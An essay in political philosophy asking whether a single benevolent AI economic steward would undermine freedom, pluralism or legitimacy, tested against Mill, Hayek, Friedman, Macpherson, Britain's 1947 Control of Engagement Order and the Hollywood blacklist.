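# Freedom, pluralism and legitimacy under a single benevolent AI economic steward

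## The steward and the objection to it

An economic steward is a single decision-maker that allocates all or nearly all of a society's goods and productive resources. Monasteries and small religious communities have lived roughly this way, nineteenth-century socialists wanted to extend the arrangement to whole nations, and several twentieth-century governments tried. Critics mostly objected that the people in charge knew too little and often wanted too much for themselves. Advances in artificial intelligence could allow an AI system to take their place. If machines did all the work in an economy and one well-meaning AI system efficiently decided who got what, it is an open question whether people would still lose their freedom, their varied ways of life, or the right to govern themselves.

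John Stuart Mill considered a human version of the steward in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). The Saint-Simonians, a school of French socialists, wanted a directing authority to assign each person an occupation and a salary according to capacity and merit. Mill thought people might accept a fixed rule such as equality, and might also accept chance or necessity. But he thought people would not put up with a few human beings judging everybody, and giving more to one and less to another as they saw fit, unless they believed those few to be "more than men" and feared supernatural punishment.

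Almost a century later the Austrian-born economist F. A. Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, quoted Mill's sentence to support his argument that economic planning ends in the loss of political freedom. His footnote places it in Book I, chapter II of Mill's work. It is in Book II, chapter I, section 4, so Hayek seems to have swapped the two numbers. The slip matters because the neighbouring lines alter the sense. Just before the sentence, Mill concedes that the scheme might work in peculiar conditions, and he cites the Jesuit missions in Paraguay, where in his view the priests had absolute authority and the people obeyed them willingly. He attributed this to the immense gap in knowledge and intellect between the few rulers and everyone else. His colonial picture of the Paraguayans is poor history, but it shows that by "more than men" he meant rulers whom people may allow to weigh them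 because they think those rulers stand far enough above them.

An AI system that predicted better than every official and had no self-interest might meet that condition better than any Jesuit did. Mill doubted that any human steward could be qualified to match work to capacity and reward to merit, and that people would submit to the result without force. A sufficiently capable AI would remove the first doubt, and the second would then depend on what people came to believe about the AI. Neither doubt settles whether people would be right to accept the arrangement. Mill's sentence is a prediction about what people will tolerate, and they have tolerated a great deal from rulers who had no good claim on them.

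Mill had some sympathy for socialism, though a reader who knows him only from Hayek's quotation might think him simply an opponent. He wrote in the same chapter that if the only choice were between communism and the society of his own day, all the difficulties of communism would be "but as dust in the balance". Helen McCabe, in *John Stuart Mill's Analysis of Capitalism and the Road to Socialism*, notes that the *Principles* also contains his own sketch of how a capitalist society might become a socialist one. He asked for each scheme to be tried on a moderate scale, at no risk to anyone except the volunteers. A steward of the whole economy rules out that kind of trial, because nobody is left outside it.

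### What the steward controls, and what to grant it

The steward controls the goods people use, such as food, housing and medicine, and productive resources such as land, energy, factories and robots. It also controls the terms on which people get any of these: the price or ration, the place in the queue, the conditions, and the answer to applicants it turns down. The terms are easy to overlook, but two towns may have the same number of flats and life in them will still differ a good deal if one rents to anyone who pays and the other first asks about the tenant's conduct.

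David McAllester's *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) describes an economy with no human involvement in manufacturing or management. Unlike any human planner so far, the steward of such an economy does not need anyone's work, so nobody can put pressure on it by striking or working slowly.

This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that the steward is knowledgeable, efficient and benevolent. Its predictions of needs and costs are good enough to act on, and no reallocation could make one person better off without making another worse off. It aims at the good of the people it serves and has no wish for power or gain of its own, like a conscientious night nurse caring for her patients.

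These are large concessions, but they leave a lot open. Many allocations are efficient. Dividing a cake between two children is efficient if no crumb is wasted, even if one child eats all of it, so efficiency doesn't determine who should have what. Efficiency is also a poor reason to prefer one steward to many competing firms. McAllester reworks a theorem of the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, in a model where production processes turn some commodities into others and the goal is to maximise consumption weighted by market price. A plan is optimal, in the sense that no small change would improve it, exactly when every intermediate good (such as an engine that goes into a car and never reaches a shop) can be given a "shadow price" so that each process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Profit-seeking competitors would reach equilibrium under the same condition.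 The model is static and linear, and McAllester sets fairness aside, so it proves little about any actual economy. Within those limits, it implies that a choice between one planner and many has to rest on something other than efficiency.

The remaining dispute is over whether people lose anything by depending on a provider that treats them well, whether it pursues the good as they see it, who gave it its aim, and whether they could dismiss it.

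### Three complaints

The first complaint is loss of freedom. Mill held that once people have enough to live on, liberty is their next strongest want, and that this want grows with their intelligence. But freedom has several meanings, and the steward does well on some and badly on others.

Negative liberty is the absence of interference by others. A woman has it when she walks across the park and nobody stops her. Substantive freedom is having the real means, and not only the permission, to live in the ways one has reason to value. A man who uses a wheelchair may be allowed into the public library, but if it has steps and no ramp, he lacks the substantive freedom to use it. Republican freedom is not being subject to anyone's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used. A lodger lacks it if her landlady could put her out tomorrow without giving a reason, even if the landlady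 is fond of her and never would. The lodger has full negative liberty, but she will probably avoid doing things that might annoy the landlady. Living at another's discretion, as she does, is called domination.

A generous steward could give people more substantive freedom than any society has so far, and it might interfere with them very little. On the republican view, it would still dominate them, however kind it was, unless something outside it could check it. Much of the disagreement is about whether people who are treated well have grounds for complaint if they depend on a power that nobody can check.

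Some related terms describe how deep such dependence goes. Discretion is the power to decide case by case rather than by a fixed public rule, as a teacher does when she marks essays on her impression of them. An outside option is what a person can still live on after refusing or offending the allocator, such as another job. Exit means leaving an arrangement for another one, and voice means protesting within it. A patient unhappy with his dentist can change dentists or complain to the one he has. Mill saw that exit has value even for people who never use it. He observed that many people stay in one town all year without thinking of leaving, but would find the same town intolerable if an authority confined them to it. Under a steward that holds everything, a dissatisfied person can leave only for alternatives that the steward also supplies.

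The second complaint concerns variety. Pluralism is the presence of many different ways of life in one society, together with arrangements that leave room for them. Mill asked whether there would be "any asylum left for individuality of character" under communism, or whether the dependence of each on all, and the surveillance of each by all, would make everyone alike. He feared the pressure of public opinion, which even a perfect planner might not prevent.

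It also matters who decides what people want. Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's own choices determine what is supplied to them, as when a café drops a soup that nobody orders. Modeled welfare is the allocator's own estimate of how well off each person would be under each allocation. A parent relies on a similar estimate when she packs the school lunch she thinks will do her child good. McAllester's economy keeps consumer sovereignty, since he treats purchases as a kind of vote. He admits that the rich have more votes, and suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. A steward that relied on modeled welfare would not need these votes. Neither method produces more positional goods, whose value depends on others having less of them or none, such as a seat in the front row. Someone has to sit further back however rich the society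 is, and the steward's benevolence towards everyone does not determine who.

The third complaint is that the steward has no right to rule. Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well. A spectator with sharper eyes than the referee may be correct about the penalty and still has no authority to award it. (Epistocracy, rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly, would hand him the whistle.)

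These complaints are worth keeping separate because one can be true without the others. A mild foreign governor might leave a people's customs and money alone and still have no right to govern them. A town might legitimately vote for measures that make all its streets the same.

### The proposal since 2023

People hoped to plan economies by computer before modern AI existed. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes Victor Glushkov's 1962 proposal to the Soviet authorities for a nationwide cybernetic network to allocate resources. The Polish economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". More recently, Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted that big data would make a planned economy possible. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) presents his claim alongside a reply from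 the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, who saw little in it that Lange had not proposed in the 1930s.

In a 2023 Project Syndicate column, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that an AI could do all the calculation and data collection that markets do, calling it "a very big if". Even if an AI could, he worried about concentrating power in a central authority. His example was the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu argued that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could, so the famine was not the result of miscalculation.

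The Ukrainian example is weaker than it looks as an objection to a benevolent steward, because it pairs good information with bad will, and the steward has good will by assumption. Acemoglu warns more generally that even seemingly benign centralisation has costs "depending on who is ultimately in control", but the steward's defenders will say that the right sort of mind is in control. The people of Ukraine also had no means of refusing, however, and that part of the example still applies to a benevolent steward.

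The idea returned to the general press in August 2026. Early that month, The Economist ran an editorial on AI as a risk to Communist China. Johannes Stenlund (2026) summarised it in *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti*, writing that the social effects of AI could become a political challenge to the party. A week later, Kommersant's *Коммунизм на открытом коде* relayed a report from the same magazine about a discussion in China of "AI communism", a planned economy run by AI instead of officials. The system would track purchases and stocks in real time and decide what to produce and how much. Another Russian summary, Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм*, attributes the idea to Chinese economists, some with ties to state planning, but names none of them. Heng-Fu Zou, a Chinese university economist, accepts in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that AI strengthens the case for certain forms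 of planning, but still defends Hayek.

Later in August, Martin Sandbu, the Financial Times's European economics commentator, made the case to Western readers. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reprints his opening, where he suggests that if AI fulfils even part of its promise, it could serve a socialist planned economy that was never realistic before. By September, the Dutch pension manager APG had put his question to its readers in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026).

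The technical dispute is about knowledge. Sandbu expects AI to predict wants and costs better than market prices could summarise them. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* quotes the passage in order to attack it. His opponents include Valentin Boboc of the Institute of Economic Affairs in London and the AI company Thinking Machines, whose statement DBx (2026) reproduces. They answer that such knowledge is tacit and local or arises only through buying and selling, so a planner who replaced markets would lose the data it needed.

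If Sandbu is right, Boboc's reply offers no further objection, because it rests wholly on feasibility and ends by remarking that markets do the job better and faster. Other commentators have raised questions that would remain even if the AI worked. Kirill Pshinik, co-founder of a Russian programming school, told Kommersant that what matters is who chooses the system's goals, data and criteria of success. Yanis Varoufakis (2026), in *AI Is reviving Chinese Marxist economics*, reports that Marxist economists in China expect automation under a state-capitalist system to undermine the extraction of value, and asks whether the result would be human flourishing or a new elite. Both men are asking about the people who control the AI. The case is harder if nobody controls it, or if those who do also mean well.

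### Ten cases and one question

No society has lived under an AI steward, so the evidence has to come from places that shared some feature with one. Each of the ten cases is used for one main argument, and most have a historical record that could count for or against it. Britain after 1945 is included because Hayek's warning was about Britain. The blacklists in Hollywood from 1947 and in Venezuela in 2004 concern people who offended those they depended on for a living. Country data on economic and political freedom show how often the two go together, and East Germany bears on the freedom to leave. The choice between food aid and cash is about who decides what people want. Singapore's public housing is included because its provider is competent, unlike most planners in the literature, and China's Great Leap because of the village experiments that followed it. The case of an AI that people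 voted for is directly about the right to rule. Kuwait and Alaska come last because their wealth could strengthen the case for a steward. Kuwait bears on the argument that abundance removes the problem, and Alaska on the freedom that an allocator can give people by paying a dividend.

A case counts against an AI steward, however well the steward behaves, if part of the argument it supports does not depend on human planners being ignorant, greedy, cruel or careless. In the Ukrainian famine, setting aside Stalin's motives removes most of the horror but leaves a population that could not refuse. If the whole argument depends on such failings, the steward's defenders can fairly reply that the case is only an argument against bad planners.

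## Britain after 1945 and Hayek's Road to Serfdom

Hayek wrote *The Road to Serfdom* in England during the war, as a warning to English socialists. He thought their plans for the peace resembled ideas he had seen spread in Germany before Hitler, often through people of goodwill who later hated the result. If he was right, a planner's good intentions are not much protection against a similar result. Little more than a year after the book came out, British voters elected a Labour government that believed in planning, which put his argument to the test.

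### From a plan to a dictator

Hayek argues that a plan for a whole economy needs agreed ends, and that people don't have them. A planner who controls all the wood must decide whether the country needs violins more than fishing rods, a choice nobody has to make in a market. To decide consistently, he needs a ranking of every person's wants against every other person's, which Hayek calls a complete ethical code. Ordinary morality contains no such ranking, since it mostly sets limits within which people do as they like. Voters may all want a plan and agree that it should serve the common welfare, while disagreeing about everything in it. Hayek compares them to people who commit themselves to travelling together before settling where to go, and who may all end up on a journey that most of them did not want.

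Parliament can't repair this by voting. A majority may prefer some plan to none even when no particular plan has a majority, and members can't sensibly amend a plan clause by clause because its parts have to fit together. They therefore hand the work to experts. Governments also leave military campaigns to generals, but a general has a single aim, while a planner has to choose between aims. Parliament thus gives away the choice of ends along with the technical detail, and can then do little except accept or reject the plan as a whole.

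The experts need discretion. Hayek contrasts this with the Rule of Law, under which a government keeps to rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use its powers. The Highway Code, for example, sets rules for driving but lets motorists choose where to go. But no rule announced in advance can settle how many pigs farmers should rear or how many buses should run. The planner decides such things as circumstances arise, and each decision puts some people's interests above others'.

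Many planners of the period replied that they would direct "only" economic life. Hayek answered that hardly anyone has purely economic ends. People want money for a newspaper, a child's schooling or a visit to a sister, and whoever controls all the means also decides which of these ends people can pursue. It would make little difference if people could spend their incomes as they pleased but the planner decided what the factories produced. In a competitive market, a customer refused by one seller can try another.

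In a planned society, an authority decides each person's place in life. Hayek argued that people bear inequality more readily, and that it hurts their dignity much less, when impersonal forces produce it. An applicant rejected by a firm learns only that this firm has no use for him. When the planning authority decides whether he is of use for anything, and how much, he has no one else to turn to. Hayek expected people to resent this, and to stop preparing for changes in trade and try to influence the authority instead.

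The planner therefore needs people to believe in his ranking. Hayek thought education could not achieve this, because knowledge does not make people share values, so the regime has to spread a creed. The planner makes up his ranking as he goes along, often guided only by his own likes and dislikes, and invents theories to make it look reasonable. Soon people are not allowed to question the factual claims in those theories either.

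In the last stage of Hayek's argument, ruthless people come to power. People who have lost patience with parliament look for a leader who can get things done, and this leader needs a large and disciplined following. Hayek thought that such a following forms most easily among people with simple and similar tastes, that propaganda draws in the gullible, and that hatred of an enemy unites it better than any positive aim. Once in power, the regime requires cruel acts and promotes those willing to carry them out. Hayek did not think any of this was inevitable, and remarked that the book would have had no point if it were.

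### Twenty-nine people

The government that took office in 1945 nationalised coal, the railways and electricity, and kept many wartime controls, including those on prices and on taking money abroad. Its *Economic Survey for 1947* distinguished totalitarian from democratic planning, and said that citizens of a democracy would not let the government make their choices for them except in an emergency such as a great war. Six months later the government took back the power to direct workers into jobs. Hayek described this in his foreword to the 1956 American edition of *The Road to Serfdom*, which a reader has transcribed in *hayeks prefaces to road to serfdom* (2013). He thought nothing better illustrated how planning drives an unwilling government to coercion.

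The Control of Engagement Order came into force on 6 October 1947. With few exceptions, employers could hire men aged 18 to 50 and women aged 18 to 40 only through the Ministry of Labour's employment exchanges. The Order also limited miners' and farm workers' freedom to leave their industries, and the ministry could direct people looking for work into jobs it considered essential. On paper, these powers applied to most of the working population.

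The ministry hardly used its power to direct people into jobs. George Isaacs, the Minister of Labour, repeatedly gave MPs the figures, which are recorded in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. According to Hansard's *control of engagement order*, by the end of 1947 the exchanges had placed 954,000 people and the ministry had directed 15. By the end of September 1948 the exchanges had filled 4,519,000 vacancies, and Hansard (1948) puts the number of people directed at 29, or about one for every 156,000 vacancies. The number was still 29 when Isaacs gave the final count in Hansard (1950). The ministry more often ordered people to stay where they were, and over the whole period it told 668 to remain in coal mining or farming.

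The government used the power on 697 people, although Hayek wrote in his foreword that it never did. He added that whether the government used it hardly mattered, because few people wait to be coerced once they know that the authorities can coerce them. An MP made the same point to Isaacs in October 1949, saying that the threat alone had had the same effect in many hundreds of cases. Isaacs replied that there was no threat (Hansard, 1949).

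The record doesn't quite settle who was right. In May 1950, Isaacs reported that ending the Order had made no significant difference in coal or farming (Hansard, 1950), which suggests that few people had been staying out of fear. But he was measuring from March, and the ministry had already abolished the "ring fences" around both industries at the end of 1949. In the Hansard debate where he announced the end of the Order, an opposition MP pointed to a steady fall in the number of miners since December. If the MP was right, the ring fence around coal had probably kept some men in mining whom nobody had ever directed there.

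### Did Britain refute him?

The American economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, thought the Order might have been the turning point of British policy. Fully enforcing it would have meant centrally assigning people to occupations. In his account, this conflicted so sharply with personal liberty that the government barely enforced the Order and soon repealed it, and a general turn from planning to markets followed. He granted that the more immediate cause of this turn was disappointment with planning, but he traced some of that disappointment to an unwillingness to violate rights that people treasured. On this reading, Hayek correctly described the choice between planning and freedom, and the British chose freedom.

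The timing gives Friedman some support. In December 1949 the House of Commons refused to annul the Order. An election in February cut Labour's majority to a handful of seats, and in March Isaacs withdrew the Order. The Conservative R. A. Butler claimed a "bloodless victory" for the opposition, while Isaacs said that he could now staff the essential industries without directing anyone. Yet the number of people sent to new jobs had stopped rising by the autumn of 1948, long before the election. Voters may have brought about the Order's withdrawal, but ministers seem to have disliked using it from early on, and we cannot tell from the record how far they feared the voters and how far they agreed with them.

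On the rival reading, Hayek's forecast failed. Britain did go some way along his road. A ministry wrote the Order under wartime regulations and MPs could only annul it or let it stand, which is close to the delegation he had described. But neither an official creed nor a strongman followed. In 1932 Harold Laski, a leading Labour theorist, had asked whether a Labour government could risk letting the next general election overturn its measures, and Hayek quoted him with alarm. The postwar Labour government did risk it, and left office after losing the 1951 election. Hayek had also written that experience on the continent taught thoughtful people to see state control of foreign exchange as "the decisive advance on the path to totalitarianism". Britain kept such controls until 1979 without becoming a dictatorship, though Friedman counted them as a real loss of freedom because they prevented British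 people from taking a holiday in the United States.

Hayek replied in the 1956 foreword that his critics had missed a main point, which was that extensive government control changes a people's character slowly, over one or two generations. Six years of Labour government therefore proved nothing, in his view. More than two generations have now passed, and in 1979 the British elected a government led by Margaret Thatcher, who admired him. Hayek had allowed for such a reversal, because he thought a people could avert the consequences if its old spirit reasserted itself in time. These allowances make his forecast hard to refute, and Britain's recovery doesn't confirm it either.

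Scholars also disagree about what the forecast covered. Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail read the book as claiming that any attempt at a welfare state ends in totalitarianism, which western Europe has disproved. Caldwell (2010), in *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State*, replies that Hayek's target was state ownership of the means of production with central planning. Libertarians had assured the economist Paul Samuelson that Scandinavian freedom would not last, and Caldwell quotes his 1964 response, "One still waits". On Caldwell's reading, Samuelson was waiting for something the book had not predicted. A proper test would need a country that voted for full nationalisation, and Caldwell knows of none. He takes the Soviet Union, Cuba and North Korea as support for what Hayek said about the effects of planning, though none of them adopted it by the democratic route Hayek described.

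The 1944 text mostly supports Caldwell. Hayek accepted a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing for all, and saw a strong case for state help with insurance against sickness and accident. In *The Publication History*, University of Chicago Press advises left-wing readers to look at chapter 3, where Hayek sets out other interventions he would accept. He made a broader claim in one passage, though, writing that German authorities in 1928, by directly controlling the use of 53 per cent of national income, indirectly controlled almost the whole economic life of the nation. Public spending exceeds half of national income in several European democracies today, but much of it goes on pensions and benefits that recipients spend as they like, so the state does not control its use in Hayek's sense.

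Hayek's later prefaces make the line harder to draw. In 1956 he declared that "hot socialism" was nearly dead in the West, but warned that the welfare state needed careful sorting out to avoid results very similar to socialism's. In his 1976 preface, also in *hayeks prefaces to road to serfdom*, he says that redistribution works more slowly and imperfectly than nationalisation but tends towards much the same outcome. He also denies there that he ever claimed every move towards socialism must end in totalitarianism. The two statements are compatible if he meant a tendency that people can resist, but the prefaces give Farrant and McPhail's reading some support.

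For an AI steward, which would be command planning on either reading, the dispute matters less than whether Hayek's case depended on the forecast at all. Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, argues that it did not. On his reading, Hayek valued democracy as a means and considered economic liberty the fundamental kind, so planners take away freedom as soon as they make people's economic choices for them, even if elections continue indefinitely. Makovi contrasts this with the 1945 reply by the Labour economist Evan Durbin, who described planning as a principle of administration in which public boards took the final economic decisions and answered, through a higher authority, to a freely elected parliament. Durbin's account describes what Labour did rather better than Hayek's warnings do, but it doesn't answer Hayek's complaint that the boards would be choosing for other people. That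 complaint would apply to an AI steward whatever happened in Britain.

### The same steps without ambition

In Hayek's account, ruthless men rise because they want power and outcompete gentler rivals for it. If an AI without ambition or favourites did the planning, nobody would compete for the planner's post, so this part of his argument would largely no longer apply. People might still compete to control the AI, which is a separate danger. Hayek anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that honourable people might approve "a dictatorship of the good", and answered that any totalitarian dictator would soon have to choose between failure and disregard of ordinary morals. Ordinary morals forbid stealing and torture whatever the purpose, but someone who serves only the good of the whole can always meet a case in which the whole would gain from them. Even a steward without malice might clear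 a village for a reservoir because it calculated that the benefit to people downstream outweighed the harm to the villagers.

Hayek's worst examples, such as the deportation of hundreds of thousands, come from regimes that treated people as material for a plan. An economy that did not need human labour would have fewer reasons to move anyone. Designers could also forbid the AI certain acts outright, but then the prohibitions would protect people, not the steward's benevolence.

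Hayek's argument that a planner needs an official creed also weakens, though less completely. His planner has to make people believe in the plan because he needs them to work for it, whereas a steward with robots does not need their labour. But if the steward aimed at people's satisfaction, it might find it easier to change what they wanted than to supply it. Hayek noticed that a planner can make myths without being conscious of it. A steward that allocated the printing presses and the airtime would have the means to do so, and Friedman's argument about dissent starts from that kind of control. Whether the steward would use those means depends on its exact aim, and "the good of the people" is too vague to tell us.

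A more capable planner would not end disagreement over ends. Hayek gave two reasons why nobody has a complete ranking of everyone's wants. The first is that no human mind can take in more than a small part of other people's needs, a limit that an AI might overcome. The second is that scales of value exist only in individual minds, so even a planner who knew all of them would have no common scale. Suppose the steward knows exactly how much a valley matters to the climbers who want it empty, to the families who want houses in it, and to a sect that buries its dead there. It still has to decide how much each group's wants should count against the others'. Counting everyone's wants equally, as the steward's defenders may suggest, is a reasonable rule, but people disagree about that too. The sect, for example, will not accept that its graves are a want like any other.

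Better prediction strengthens one of Hayek's points. He thought legislators could be impartial because they did not know which particular people a general law would help. When a government foresees how a measure will affect particular people, choosing the measure means choosing the winners. A steward that could predict how every household would fare under every possible rule would never have the legislator's ignorance, even if it governed entirely by rules. Hayek overstates how much impartiality depends on ignorance, since a mother who knows exactly how each possible holiday would suit each of her children can still be fair to them. But she needs some idea of fairness to do it, and the child who loses out knows that she chose.

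Half of Hayek's point about control of the means, the part about jobs, no longer applies if human work disappears. He thought that for most people some freedom in choosing a job probably mattered more than freedom in spending, and the British Order was about jobs. An automated steward has no reason to send anyone down a mine. His argument about consumption stands almost unchanged, because it never assumed a greedy planner. He conceded that a planning authority would probably not exploit its monopoly for profit, but objected that it would still decide what people got and on what terms.

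The steward could answer by imitating a market. It could give everybody money and produce whatever they ordered, so that people with odd tastes would only have to pay the price and would not be judged. Most of the complaint would then lapse in daily life. But the steward could change the terms at any time, and its customers would have no other supplier, so they would be in the position of the lodger whose landlady is fond of her. Isaacs and his critics disagreed about whether people in that position would also behave like her and avoid giving offence. A steward with a long record of never punishing anyone might well give them less reason to do so than a ministry did.

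It is unclear whether people would resent an AI's decisions as they resent an official's. Hayek offers little evidence that inequality hurts more when someone has decided it than when it arises by accident, and he admits that prolonged mass unemployment may affect many people in much the same way as deliberate inequality. Caldwell remarks that people who lose out in markets often blame the greed of businesses rather than impersonal forces.

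An AI is hard to place on either side of Hayek's line between impersonal forces and personal decisions. It has no spite, so its refusal should hurt less than one from a clerk with a grudge. But Hayek's impersonal forces were circumstances that nobody controls or can foresee with certainty, and the steward would both control and foresee them. If it refused a woman the house by the lake, it would have compared her with her neighbours and chosen somebody else. She could always put the clerk's refusal down to bias, but she could not do that with a steward that was fair and knew everything about her, so in one way its refusal would be worse.

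The steward could avoid most of these judgments. Hayek thought complete equality was the only simple rule that would tell a planner what to do. He set aside the question of incentives, which would matter little if nobody had to work, and objected that no socialist movement with that aim had ever won much support. He also saw that equal treatment does not produce equal lives, because people differ. A man who needs dialysis needs more than his neighbour, and the steward must weigh cases again to decide how much more. The steward could draw lots for things it cannot divide, such as the house by the lake. The woman would then have lost to chance, which Mill expected people to put up with. These devices work by taking discretion away from the steward, so they last only as long as something prevents the steward from taking it back.

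In Britain, Parliament and workers limited how freely the government could use its power. MPs repeatedly made Isaacs account for his 29 directions, and an opposition was ready to replace him. He also needed the goodwill of the people he was trying to keep in the mines and on the farms, and when he gave up the Order he credited "the loyal co-operation of our workers". A steward that runs on machines doesn't need anyone's co-operation. Voters and their representatives could still put pressure on it, but only if the people who set it up had kept a way to question and dismiss it.

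## Two blacklists: Hollywood from 1947, Venezuela in 2004

The MPs who questioned George Isaacs did not depend on his ministry for their living. If he could have stopped their pay, or refused them paper for their leaflets, some would probably have kept quiet. Friedman made this kind of independence central to his case for markets. He thought economic power could check political power only while different people held each.

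### Paper, a printer and a hall

Friedman imagined a man in a socialist society who wants to publish the case for capitalism. A government mill has to sell him the paper, a government press has to print his work, the post office has to deliver it, and a government agency has to rent him a hall. (David Henderson, an economist, reprinted the passage on Econlib in 2016.) Any of the four can stop him without arresting or censoring him, since an official can always claim that paper is short this year. In a market economy, paper mills seldom ask what their customers print. The man still needs money, but he only has to persuade a few people who have some. Friedrich Engels, whose family owned cotton mills, supported Karl Marx for years, and the other mill owners could not forbid it.

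Friedman opened his chapter with the thesis that a socialist society "cannot also be democratic", in the sense of guaranteeing individual freedom. In the passage about the paper mill he was more careful. He could not say that preserving dissent under socialism was utterly impossible, only that it was very difficult, and that socialists who cared about freedom had not made a respectable start on designing the institutions for it. This more careful claim is harder to refute, and the designers of an AI steward could try to meet the challenge it poses.

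The Swedish economist Assar Lindbeck responded to Friedman's challenge at a symposium where Friedman presented excerpts from his book. Lindbeck could easily imagine a country where the government owned all the means of production but there were still elections, civil liberties and state newspapers that printed articles from several parties, as long as the country had a pluralist political culture from the start. He thought the mass media were crucial and suggested leaving them in private hands. That would help, but under an economic steward a private newspaper would still have to get its newsprint, electricity and premises from the steward, and its readers would have to get their subscription money there too.

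Essential Scholars (2022), a website about economic thinkers, retells Friedman's argument using meeting halls, and adds that a market gives somebody a reason to build another hall. Its historical example is Winston Churchill, who spent much of the 1930s warning Britain about Hitler while the state-owned BBC refused to sell him airtime. The example is a little unfair, because the BBC sold airtime to nobody. But it had no competitor in Britain, and Churchill had no other way to reach a mass audience by radio. He had more options in newspapers, and when the Evening Standard dropped his column in 1938 over foreign policy, the Daily Telegraph took it on.

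### The man called Robert Rich

In 1947 a committee of the US House of Representatives held hearings on Communism in the film industry. Ten writers and directors, soon known as the Hollywood Ten, refused to tell the committee whether they were Communists and went to prison for contempt of Congress. Before the end of 1947, the heads of the big studios met in New York and announced that they would not knowingly employ a Communist. The industry's blacklist eventually included about 150 people.

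Friedman took the rest of the story from a January 1959 *Time* article, which he quotes in the passage on Econlib. Two years earlier, the writer of *The Brave One*, credited as Robert Rich, had won an Oscar that nobody came forward to collect. The film's producer, Frank King, insisted that Rich was a young man with a beard who lived in Spain. In fact he was Dalton Trumbo, one of the Ten. This embarrassed the Academy, which had barred Communists and anyone who had pleaded the Fifth Amendment from the competition. King defended using Trumbo's script: "We have an obligation to our stockholders to buy the best script we can." He said that every company in town had used blacklisted writers, and *Time* reported that those writers had written at least 15 per cent of current Hollywood films.

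Friedman thought Communism would destroy all freedom, but he also thought a free society could not tolerate depriving a man of his living for promoting it. He condemned the Hollywood blacklist and credited the market with defeating it. Studios that kept to the ban lost good scripts, and King and others cared more about making money than about keeping to the ban.

This defence works better for writers than for other people. Trumbo could sell a script under a false name, but an actor would be recognised on screen, and a director has to be on set. The director Edward Dmytryk, another of the Ten, got back to work by breaking with the Communists and testifying against former comrades in 1951. The market also worked slowly. Trumbo needed false names for more than a decade, and a writer who must hide his identity can't bargain very hard over his fee.

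Friedman's critics use the same story to show that private employers can also punish opinions. Although the studios were rivals, they united behind the blacklist within weeks. Friedman did not deny this, and he objected to the blacklist largely because the studios had colluded. Henderson disagrees with him. He thinks the producers who refused to hire Trumbo were exercising their own freedom, and that the blacklist would be intolerable only where they broke contracts or acted out of fear that politicians would pursue them. When a reader suggested that Friedman's complaint was about collusion, Henderson replied that he and Friedman had always disagreed over whether collusion is an unfree act.

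Henderson's exception applies to much of what happened. The studios made their announcement a month after a congressional committee had publicly investigated their industry, so private firms were enforcing a ban that politicians had wanted. Hollywood is therefore poor evidence that private owners will resist a government. It is better evidence that some owners will break a ban when many have to keep it and each can profit from breaking it.

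A steward with no wish for gain would lack the profit motive that saved Trumbo's career, so it would have to protect dissenters on purpose. King did not have to like Trumbo or care about free speech to hire him. He wanted a good script at a low price and was willing to lie about who wrote it.

### Twenty funders

Simple arithmetic makes Friedman's point more precise. Suppose a dissenter asks 20 funders for money to start a newspaper, and each independently refuses with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 88 per cent. If there is only one such funder, or if the 20 agree to act as one, the chance of getting the money is 10 per cent.

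The funders dislike the dissenter equally in all these cases, and only the number of separate decisions has changed. If they collude half the time and decide separately the other half, the dissenter's chance is about 49 per cent. Having many funders also helps less when an opinion is very unpopular. If each funder refuses with probability 0.99, twenty of them give the dissenter only an 18 per cent chance, and it would take about 210 to bring it back to 88 per cent. The most hated opinions need either a great many possible backers or one unusual one, such as Engels, the cotton manufacturer who supported Marx.

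The steward's defenders can use the same arithmetic. A single funder that refused only one dissenter in a hundred would give each of them a 99 per cent chance, which is better than 20 hostile capitalists offer. So the number of funders doesn't settle the matter. With one funder, however, everything depends on how that funder decides. If it decides that an opinion is worthless, it will refuse everybody who holds it, whereas 20 separate funders who misjudge the opinion will usually do so in different ways, and someone who holds it will get through.

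### Macpherson's reply

The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson (1968), in *Elegant Tombstones*, attacked a different step in Friedman's reasoning. Friedman began with a simple economy of households, each with enough resources to produce for itself. A household trades only if it gains by trading, so nobody coerces anybody. He then claimed that a modern economy works the same way as long as people are free to enter or refuse any particular exchange. He argued that workers and customers are protected from coercion because they can go to other employers and other shops.

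Macpherson pointed out that the households were also safe because they could refuse to trade at all. A worker who owns no land, tools or savings can refuse any particular employer, but he has to work for somebody. Friedman accepted that people who have no choice are coerced, so Macpherson argued that Friedman had failed by his own standard to show that capitalism co-ordinates people without coercion. Shiraishi (2014) reports in *Macpherson and Non-Market Democracy* that Macpherson went on to claim that the capitalist market inevitably reduces freedom.

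The logical point seems right, but it weakens Friedman's account of voluntary exchange more than his account of dissent. Trumbo had to sell scripts to somebody, so he was not free in Macpherson's sense, but he kept writing because he could choose among buyers. Someone who must work for one of twenty employers is in a weak position, but someone with only one possible employer is in a much weaker one, and Friedman's argument about dissent depends only on that difference.

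Socialists have often cited Macpherson against Friedman, but an economic steward fares no better under his test. If the steward of a fully automated economy gave everyone an unconditional income, the pressure to work that Macpherson described would disappear. People would still have to get their food, housing and electricity from the steward. They could refuse any particular thing it offered, which is the freedom Macpherson thought insufficient, but they could not do without the steward altogether unless they had land or machines of their own.

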